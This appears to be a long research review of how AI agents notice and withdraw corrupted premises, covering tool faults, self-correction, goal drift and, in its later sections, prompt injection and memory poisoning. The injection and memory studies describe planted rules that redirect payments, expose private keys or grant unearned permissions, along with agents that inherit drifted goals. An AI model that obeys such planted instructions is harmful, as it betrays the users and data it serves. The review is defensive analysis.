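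A HotpotQA run ends with the answer, however, while the library agent has to keep working. For an agent with a memory store, a silent recovery is at best a partial withdrawal. Suppose that at turn 30 the agent scans the right library, finds a flaw and correctly but quietly drops the release. The memory store still contains "library cleared, release Friday", customers still have the email, and the agent starts its next session with no record that either is wrong.

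Recovery can also take many tokens. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports that successful runs of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, used 73% more tokens on average when the researchers disturbed them. The median hardly changed, so a few very long recoveries caused the increase.

### Error messages and plausible values

Kraishan's experiments, which found that reasoning models noticed fewer faults than ordinary ones, also show what agents respond to. The 1,920 trials used six models and 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel booking service. In most trials, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally. When the fault was a plausible wrong value, the result kept its usual format but contained an error, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list that was missing an item. A separate model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, judged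 from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem (%) | Task ended in the same state as a run without a fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked normally | 26.8 | 63.3 |
| Timed out | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Was no longer available | 91.2 | 39.9 |
| Rejected a parameter as unknown | 91.2 | 59.2 |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 58.8 | 60.4 |

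Agents detected the three faults that came with an error message at almost the same rate, 91.3% overall, although these faults call for quite different responses. The rate for wrong values was 32.5 points lower, and even that overstates how well agents detect them, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the control cases, where the call had succeeded. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content of a result. Catching a wrong value is harder than reading an error message because the agent must compare the value with something else it knows, such as the size of the tank when the reported fuel level exceeds it.

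The last column measures how agents acted, which didn't track how often they detected faults. Agents nearly always noticed that a tool had disappeared, yet this was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. They missed many wrong values but still ended in the usual state about as often as two runs without faults matched each other. The final state may not reveal every effect of a fault, since a wrong value that the agent only reads may change what it tells the user without changing the environment.

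Overall, agents recovered in 55.6% of trials when they treated the result as a problem and in 55.7% when they didn't. These rates may obscure a benefit from noticing, because wrong values were the hardest fault to detect but one of the easiest to recover from. Among trials with the same fault, noticing was associated with higher odds of recovery (odds ratio 1.51), but the odds ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

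All these detection rates measure how often agents say that an earlier turn was wrong. An agent that distrusted a value and silently ignored it counts as not having noticed, and the HotpotQA results suggest there may be many such cases.

Kraishan added a line to the prompt telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. This did not improve detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A short warning had improved detection in *Tools Fail*, but there the models were asked to judge a single output. Kraishan's agents had to spot the anomaly in the middle of other work, as the library agent must.

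*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on 15,456 cases. Within a single call, changes to the tool's results lowered success more than changes to the tool descriptions, the user's request or the running conditions.

### A warning with something to do next

Ordinary software can catch some of the errors the model misses. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns rules from records of normal tool use, such as that prices are positive or that an order's status comes from a fixed list. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result in place and attaches a note, which the agent can ignore, naming the broken rule and listing tools the agent could use to recover.

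On difficult tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools fail without an error message, the notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across DeepSeek V4 Flash, V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.7 Max. This improvement came even though the prompt already told every agent to inspect unexpected results. The notes still helped when the DeepSeek models had a budget for reasoning.

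Panthi and Abdelfattah then tested parts of the note separately. Without the list of tools, the note did no better than no note, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. Details about the broken rule made no detectable difference, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. Telling these models only that a result was suspect did not get them to recover, but they did better when the same message also showed them a next step. If this carries over to older premises, which the study did not test, a retraction notice should say that the old scan was wrong and explain how to scan the right library.

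The program detects only faults that its rules can express. On faults modelled on real incidents, it caught about 46%, including 25 of 30 in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. The notes made no difference to completion on these tasks, because about two thirds of the runs succeeded despite the fault. Where the researchers could trace the wrong value, it spread to later steps in roughly one run in five, and about two thirds of those runs still passed. Passing a task is therefore poor evidence that an agent has stopped using a bad value.

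Outcome Monitors would probably have missed the scan of the wrong library. One of its rules can require a result to repeat the name in the request, but here the agent had requested the wrong library, so the names would match.

### The agent's own mistakes

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied naturally occurring mistakes. They collected 2,518 runs of agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and several open-weight models, covering software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. The agent went on to fail the task in 69.5% of runs and never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%. Most acknowledgements followed an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, the agent caught its mistake in only about one run in seven.

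Here too, noticing mistakes more often did not mean recovering from them more often. Software engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests forced a repair. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had little feedback on whether a fix had worked. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of three models in which error detection rates also did not predict success in correcting errors. The library agent gets no useful feedback of this kind, because its tests pass whichever library the scanner examined.

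A model might overlook its own mistake because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't apply what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by placing the same wrong statement, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then continues. If it reaches the right answer in the first case but not in the second, it had the knowledge to correct the error. Tsui defines the blind spot as

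1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its score when the errors are its own instead of the user's, so a model that scores 80% on the user's errors and 20% on its own would have a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot for 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Inserting "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, without training or any hint about what was wrong.

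Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show a writer correcting a mistake. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples rich in corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training data is full of corrections, had a small or negative blind spot. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to current agents, most of which reason before they act. That figure also depends on planted errors. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

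These scores record whether the final answer is right, so they measure how agents act rather than whether they notice an error. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model says that a particular claim is wrong in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They told models to audit their reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated a wrong claim from that reasoning word for word as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these versions significantly raised the rate at which the model named and rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected wrong arithmetic in 16.7% of cases when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, and in 70% when it also appeared as a memory entry. Telling the same model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

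The final answers barely changed. The models had often worked out the right result without mentioning the error, and the new label mainly made them mention it. That would still help an agent whose software waits for an explicit report. But an agent that hasn't found its mistake doesn't know which claim to repeat, whereas Chen and colleagues did. Labels can also mislead. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from memory in 3.3% of cases by default, but in 70% when told to treat memory as true and not to verify it. An agent with a standing instruction to trust its notes could accept "library cleared" just as uncritically.

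Models don't reliably challenge what users tell them, either. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong equations to maths questions in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* and found that models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 attempted a correction in only 14.5% of cases. The models seem to have treated the equations as instructions. The user's error in Tsui's tests was a wrong answer to a question, which is a natural thing to correct, whereas an equation given to help solve a problem looks like something to use. A scan report in an agent's history is more like the equation than the wrong answer.

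### What a model's internal state predicts

A model that has the knowledge to reject its own wrong answer but doesn't correct it may have failed to detect the error, or may have detected it without reporting it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, examined the internals of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to tell which. They asked each model for, say, a politician born in New York City. If it answered "Hillary Clinton" but gave a different birthplace for her when asked separately, they kept the case, because the model had the knowledge to reject its answer. When they let the models continue writing after such answers, the models admitted the mistake in 1.5 to 25.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question.

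Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate right from wrong answers using a model's internal state just after the answer. The training questions came from other datasets. On the new questions, the probe was poor at predicting whether an answer was right, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. Yang and Jia interpret the probe's output as the model's belief at that moment, which can differ from what the model says when asked directly. On this reading, the models mostly failed to retract wrong answers because they had not noticed the errors.

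One test of whether this internal state affects what the model says uses the vector v = h⁺ − h⁻, where h⁺ is the average state after right answers and h⁻ is the average after wrong ones. Subtracting a multiple of v from the state after a new answer pushes it towards "wrong", and models then took back over 70% of their answers. Adding a multiple of v pushes the state towards "right", and models then took back almost none. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions like the one about politicians. About half of the answers in this test were wrong.

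| Condition | Wrong answers the model took back (%) | Share of withdrawn answers that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 25.8 | 90.1 |
| "is" added after the answer | 57.4 | 82.5 |
| "is" added, state pushed towards "wrong" | 97.2 | 50.3 |
| "is" added, state pushed towards "right" | 32.1 | 98.5 |
| Fine-tuned to confirm or reject its answers | 84.5 | 78.2 |

Adding the word "is" more than doubled the retraction rate because the model could no longer stop at the name and had to say something about it. Adding "Wait" may help partly for the same reason. Pushing the model's internal state towards "wrong" made it take back nearly every wrong answer, but also nearly every right one. Fine-tuning worked better because it brought the internal state closer to the facts, so the model was better at taking back only wrong answers.

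Yang and Jia also traced how the change takes effect. When they copied only the altered attention weights into an unaltered model, it retracted 59.4% of its wrong answers, hardly more than before. Copying the altered values raised this to 97.8%. The information the model had stored about its answer therefore mattered far more than how strongly the model attended to that answer.

A model that admits an error may still not correct it. When the researchers pushed Llama 3.1 8B to reject a mistaken step in a maths problem, it reached the right answer in only 20% of cases. The study excludes reasoning models and examines only the words immediately after an answer. It therefore shows why a small model might let a mistake pass at the time, but gives much less evidence about whether a current agent would notice one from thirty-six turns earlier.

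### Asking another model to find the mistake

If the agent doesn't notice, a second model could read the history and look for the mistake. Rahman and colleagues gave this task to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At best, a model found 26.8% of first mistakes in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, but every model either flagged too many good runs or missed too many bad ones. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record as ElephantAgent's auditor, but its task was much easier.

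Training seems to help more than size. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the annotated runs. It located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, including in a scientific field that its training had not covered. Developers could use such a model to detect mistakes for dependency records or rollback, which cannot detect them on their own.

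Rereading earlier turns would not find every corrupted premise. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. By that definition, an agent makes a mistake if it asks for a scan of the wrong library when the right name is already in its history, but not if it trusts a signing key that the owner revokes three weeks later. Rereading the old turns would not reveal the revocation. To catch it, the agent or its software has to connect new information to the old premise when that information arrives, or check the premise again before acting on it.

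## Whether a longer history makes errors harder to remove

At turn 40, thirty-six turns of text separate the user's message from the scan report it refers to. A gap like this can make an early error harder to withdraw for three reasons that are easy to confuse. The history is longer, so the model may overlook the right item. A larger share of the history may be wrong, so the model may continue a pattern of mistakes. More conclusions may depend on the error, so the agent has more to withdraw. Better handling of long text would help only with the first problem. The library agent would have to withdraw the approval and the Friday date even if its history fitted on one page.

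Ordinary agent runs rarely separate the effect of a context's length from the effect of what it contains. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent playing Pokémon that tended to repeat past actions once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. The observation is anecdotal, and the agent may have been struggling with the amount of text or copying its own earlier moves, which by then filled the context.

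### How small error rates compound

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even if the history does the model no harm. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes *t* steps without an error with probability *pᵗ*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps *H* at which the chance of an error-free run falls to *s*:

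*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.5%, it takes about 138.

Sinha and colleagues compared this with a very simple task. The model has a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been the same on every turn, it would have been only about 95.5%, even on the first.

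A gradual decline in accuracy could produce the same result. The hypothetical figures below compare a constant accuracy of 99% with one that starts at 99% and falls by half a percentage point each turn.

| Turns completed | Chance of no mistake so far, constant accuracy (%) | Chance of no mistake so far, falling accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1 | 90.4 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 71.8 |
| 15 | 86.0 | 49.9 |
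| 30 | 74.0 | 7.3 |

Accuracy fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline therefore came from the models making new mistakes more often, not from old errors carried forward.

### Histories with a chosen share of errors

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

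Larger models overcame the effect of a long history, but not the effect of errors in it. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. One possible explanation is that models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including bad ones.

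The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. With thinking mode on, they were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in their earlier answers, even when every one was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers.

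Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to think step by step still made more mistakes after a faulty history. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but made it run out of context sooner. The thinking Qwen3 models gained almost nothing from this and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

A sliding window of recent turns worked better, and Gemma 3 12B lasted longer as the researchers made the window smaller. The window suits a running total because each new total depends only on the previous total and the new number. It would not suit the library agent, which still needs the report from turn 4. Even with a running total, the window keeps the latest total, so if that total is wrong, the model goes on adding to it.

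Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic work by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks). The researchers based these estimates on their own reading of the logs and had no edited histories for comparison, so they can't show that earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

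### A wrong value that persists

An agent that receives a retraction notice has to undo an old mistake, which is different from avoiding new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured the two separately in Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off. The model processed up to 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to write a counter that went up by one, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of processing the record.

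A longer history affected these abilities differently. Over 20 runs, the counter was right on all 8,000 lines, and errors in copying and adding stayed below 0.5% per step throughout. The rate of first errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The model missed a quarter of the codes from 150 steps earlier and a tenth of those from 300, but it didn't get worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. It also reported new codes as duplicates once before step 200 and 39 times afterwards. Length therefore seems to reduce accuracy most when the model has to connect a new message with an old item, as the library agent must to locate the faulty scan. Larger Qwen3 models made far fewer of these errors.

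In a follow-up, Serval changed a single value in the model's own history, at about step 100, to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model kept adding one correctly, so the measure that Sinha and colleagues used would have shown no errors after the edit. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

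A last experiment tested whether one reminder is enough. Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record and added different kinds of help. The irrelevant text alone disrupted the counter in most runs.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error, of 20 | Lines with a wrong counter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 | 37 |
| Irrelevant block and a reminder of the true count | 0 | 0 |
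| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 | 43 |
| Irrelevant block, with one reminder after the first error | 15 | 21 |

In the 15 runs that had gone wrong, a single reminder had mixed results. The counter never recovered in five runs, recovered for good in four, recovered but later failed again in four, and recovered only briefly in one. In the remaining run, the error came too late to judge. The user's message at turn 40 is also a single reminder, but a weaker one because it doesn't supply the right value. These results come from one small model on an artificial task, but they suggest that an agent should keep a retraction notice in view for as long as the old conclusions stay in its history.

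Serval's reminders were always right because the experimenter supplied them. In PoS, the system presented in *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead maintains its own written description of the current state of the world and of what it still has to learn or do, and chooses its actions from that description. After each observation the agent drafts an update, and a checker looks for entries that conflict with each other or with the evidence, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed. PoS had the best overall score on four benchmarks with each of three models, and continued to perform well as the context grew. However, the checker examines only new and changed entries, so at turn 40 the library agent would still have to recognise that its entry for the approval needed changing.

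### Conversations that take a wrong turn

Errors can also persist in short histories. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the user asks for a 35-minute playlist, then for songs by Taylor Swift, then for some by Maroon 5, and finally for 20 minutes of Swift and 15 of Maroon 5. A model that has already divided the time equally must then drop that guess.

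The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Splitting the instruction across several messages lowered scores by 39% on average. When the models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Length also explains little of it, since every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens and most fitted within 8,000. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, spreading the instruction over just two messages caused a large drop.

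The models could often still solve the problems. Their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Much depended on what a model did early on. In the maths and programming tasks, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they gave their first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a single message, which suggests that the models patched their earlier work and kept parts they no longer needed.

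Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead blame the drop on a mismatch of intent in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. If they are right, some of these failures happen because the model misreads what the user wants, rather than because it fails to withdraw an earlier answer.

Laban and colleagues tried warning the model in advance that the instructions would arrive in pieces, which raised scores by about 1%. Having the user repeat everything said so far in each message recovered more, about 15 to 20%. They also tried telling the model in a final message that its earlier solutions were wrong, listing all the requirements and asking it to try again. This helped, but scores stayed below those achieved when all the instructions came in a single message.

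That last result is strong evidence that old answers do harm. The final message contained everything the model needed and explicitly rejected its previous attempts, and the scoring gave credit for the best answer anywhere in the conversation. The main remaining difference between these models and those given a single message was the earlier conversation in their context. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to gather their requirements into one message and start a new conversation, similar to the fresh session described earlier.

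### When a change of answer is not an error

A long history can also change a model's answers even if it contains no identifiable mistake. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 to 13.5%.

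These figures count every change of answer, whether or not the new answer is worse. Most of the questions have no agreed answer, and a model given a good argument should sometimes change its answer. The AGM postulates for revision require an agent to accept new information. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly here but would be useless to a user trying to correct it.

Some of the changes in models' answers are harder to defend. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, and Grok 4 still changed its answers in 83 to 90% of cases after reading a selection of conservative texts. They conclude that the overall framing of the material influenced the model's answers more than any particular fact did. This is a difficulty for dependency records, because if a conclusion rests on the general tone of 80,000 words, there is no single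 premise to record, and the agent could remove the influence only by setting the whole text aside.

Longer extracts from conservative books generally produced more changes, but with progressive books the changes came early or not at all. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, their stated views changed within the first few rounds, but the actions they chose kept changing as the conversation continued. Asking an agent for its opinion may therefore miss a change in what it does. The experiment ended as soon as the models had answered again, so it doesn't show whether a later retraction would reverse the change.

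### Continuing another model's record

The right answer is clearer in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026). An agent runs a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from concerned outsiders urge it to invest in environmentally friendly companies instead. The researchers score its drift from 0, when all the money is in stocks that fit the instructions, to 1, when none of it is. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very close to 0.

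Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models a record of 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, with the original instructions still at the top, and let them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had stayed on task when working alone, continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

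In a variant of the test, the instructions told the agent to reduce emissions at first and switch to profit once it reached a threshold. GPT-4o-mini again produced the early record, this time with 32 steps in the first phase. Most of the newer models recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the fund's existing environmental stocks. The library agent would make the same mistake if it ordered a new scan but didn't change the Friday date. Only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all the drift within ten steps. Most models drifted less after a first phase of 16 steps, but the shorter run had both less text and fewer old decisions, so either could explain the difference.

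The wording of the instructions explains part of this. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly required the whole budget, including stocks already held, to serve the goal. The setting matters too. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. They could re-sort the queue at each step and had no earlier purchases to reverse.

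### How far reasoning protects a model

Reasoning models do not appear to be immune to errors in their history. The evidence for immunity comes largely from the running-sum task, with some support from the small self-correction blind spot that Tsui found in such models, and the other experiments count against it. In the split conversations, o3 kept 64% of its single-message performance and DeepSeek-R1 61%, about the same as the models that didn't reason. The two reasoning models' replies were a third longer on average, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user said. In the fund experiment, reasoning helped some models much more than others. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions partway through a run, the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably switched to the new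 goal and the standard version did not. But the thinking version still failed to recover when it inherited the record of a run that had drifted from its goal.

These results are compatible if reasoning mainly stops a model from imitating earlier mistakes. The running-sum task requires only that, because the rule is explicit, the dictionary is in view, and errors in the previous total don't affect the score. A model continuing the fund task also has to find and reverse earlier decisions that no longer make sense. GPT-5.1 did this consistently, so reasoning models can do it, and models released since may do it more often.

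None of these studies varied only the number of conclusions that rested on one error while keeping the length of the history and the share of errors fixed. The closest evidence is from FALLOUT, where errors were more common for objects further from the failure, but the agent's context usually contained nothing about the failure.

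## Whether injected instructions can be withdrawn like mistakes

Most of the corrupted premises discussed so far have been false or outdated statements. An injected instruction is different because an order is neither true nor false. Suppose the release page that the library agent read at turn 6 also contained a planted line telling it to send a copy of every release notice to an outside address. No evidence could show that this line is false, and it isn't obvious how either classical account would handle it, since both are about what an agent believes.

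### An order as a belief about its source

An agent can fit the order into either account by recording why it should obey. It copies the notices because it believes the company asked for this, and that belief can be false. In Doyle's system, the plan to send copies would have a justification that needs "the company asked for this" to be IN. If the user later writes that nobody at the company asked, the belief becomes OUT, and so does the plan.

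Withdrawing an injected instruction is in one respect easier than withdrawing a fact. After the wrong scan, the agent has to scan again, but if nobody with authority gave an order, the agent has nothing to investigate. The agent should still do what the instruction said if that action has other support. For example, if the planted text also told the agent to run the tests before each release, and company policy requires the same, the agent should keep running them.

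Withdrawing an injected instruction like a mistake works only if the model's behaviour depends on a belief about the instruction's source that a correction can change. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to read from a model's internal state whether it represents a piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or its own reasoning. When they relabelled an entire conversation as the user's, the probes still identified text written in the style of the model's reasoning as its own reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, the same as under the correct labels. In a separate test of 1,000 attacks on agents, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where they measured the most.

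Telling the model that the text came from a web page may therefore correct what it says about the source without changing how it represents the text. Ye and colleagues did not test corrections, and the models they studied, which included GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight models, are no longer current.

A retraction notice in the context window is itself an instruction, so later text may override it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests agents that keep their whole history in context and are told to forget an item. GPT-5.6 Luna withheld the item in 28 to 36% of attempts to extract it by four ordinary kinds of questioning, but in only 9.7% when the prompt also included text meant to override its instructions. Keeping a secret is harder than not relying on a premise, so these figures probably overstate the problem for withdrawal. But if an agent ignores an injected instruction only because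 a later message told it to, an attacker who can add another message may be able to make the agent follow the instruction again.

### What remains after the injection

In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) tracked four kinds of injected content over 20 turns: a false fact, a preference, a persona and an instruction. After the injection, the conversation moved on to other topics, and occasional questions tested whether the content still affected the model. The table shows how many of five runs followed the injected content at the start and at turn 20.

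| Injected content | Qwen2.5-coder-3B | Qwen2.5-coder-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 0, then 5 | 0, then 5 | 0, then 0 |
| Preference | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 |
| Persona | 5, then 0 | 5, then 0 | 3, then 5 |
| Instruction | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 5 |

In three of the twelve combinations, the model ignored the content at first but followed it in every run by turn 20. A developer who tested only right after the injection would have concluded that it had failed. The table shows that delayed effects can happen, but not how common they are, because it covers only five runs per combination and the models are old.

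Only the preference persisted in every model. Wang suggests that a model can sometimes reject a false fact because it learned the correct one in training, but has nothing to check a preference for one programming language against. The difference between facts and instructions may therefore matter in practice, although both Qwen models eventually adopted the false fact.

In another experiment, Wang told models to check their own replies for injected content before answering. The share of contaminated replies fell from 100% to 55% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, stayed at 75% for GPT-4o-mini and rose from 70% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4. When a separate call checked the facts without seeing the contaminated conversation, contamination fell in all eight models tested, by 20 to 79%. This supports checking in a fresh context, as advocates of discarding the history recommend.

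An injected instruction can also outlast the conversation. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates three events that a single success rate would combine: the agent reads an unauthorised rule (exposure), its memory store contains the rule afterwards (retention), and the agent follows the rule in a later decision (adoption). In one example, an imported note names a different recipient for expense payments. The researchers check whether the agent has saved this as a rule, delete the note, and start a new session with an ordinary request for an expense summary. The request doesn't mention the rule or the false recipient.

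The tests covered the agents OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an agent had retained a rule from outside content, it later adopted the rule in 59 to 76% of cases. In an average of 56% of cases, it adopted the rule, completed the task and showed no unusual behaviour, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Both rates exclude cases in which the agent did not retain the rule. The exposure task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which made retention more likely than in ordinary work.

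Time alone removed few of the rules. In a separate test with Claude Code, four unrelated sessions reduced adoption of retained rules from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some cases, the agent followed a rule after the four sessions that it had not followed at first.

A smaller test used Claude Haiku 5.5, a current model, and put the rule in an image on a web page. The agent later made the attacker's choice in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. In six of the cases where it made the attacker's choice, the check had found no complete rule in memory, so searching the memory store for the rule and deleting it would not have helped.

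### Refusing an order without removing it

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted rules directly in the files that coding agents load or consult as memory. The three rules called for exposing a private key in new code, installing an outdated package with known flaws, and recommending a particular credit card. Each trial had a task that gave the agent a chance to follow the rule, then an unrelated session, then a second such task. The table averages the results over the three rules, with ten trials for each.

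| Model | Tasks in which the agent followed the rule (%) | Trials in which the rule was still in memory at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

Opus 4.7 never exposed the key or recommended the card, but it nearly always left both rules in place. In one reply, it called the credit card rule a probable injection, answered without following it and asked the user whether to delete it. This withdrew the rule for that answer only, so if the user doesn't reply and a weaker model runs the next session, that model may obey it. Caution about deleting is also useful, though, because an agent that deletes rules on suspicion will sometimes delete the user's own.

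Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first tasks and 100% of second ones. Gadgil and colleagues explain that the first task left the harmful code in a project file, which the model then treated as a precedent. Deleting the planted rule between the two tasks would have left that precedent in place. The translation fails here too, because an example in a file involves no belief about who gave an order. Rollback would also remove the file, if the saved state included it and someone knew when the rule had arrived.

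The researchers did not study how the rules got into memory. They did try to use outside content to make agents overwrite their own memory files, but this did not easily succeed.

### How a rumour becomes a fact

An agent can withdraw an order by withdrawing a belief about its source only if it has a record of that source. Memory systems often lose this record when they condense a conversation into notes. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) followed a remark about a fictional employee, Alice, through Mem0, one of the memory systems in the FALLOUT tests. Alice is actually allowed only to view files.

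| Stage | Wording or action | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" | Nothing yet; this is hearsay with a source |
| Memory store | "Alice's clearance is admin" | The source and the hedge are gone, and the record has a date |
| Later session | The store returns the record when Alice requests access | The agent has no sign that anyone doubted it |
| Decision | The agent grants the request | An unverified remark has become a permission |

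Mem0 and LangMem turned the hedged remark into a flat statement every time, while a simple store that kept each message word for word never did.

The wording mattered more than the source. When told plainly that Alice was an administrator, all five models granted 81% of requests, and attributing the claim to a user reduced this substantially only for Claude Haiku. When the sentence included "probably", the two Claude models granted none and the others granted 24 to 40%. When the claim was recorded as never verified, every model granted 1% or less. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a source by how the text sounds. The memory store had therefore removed the words that would have protected the agent.

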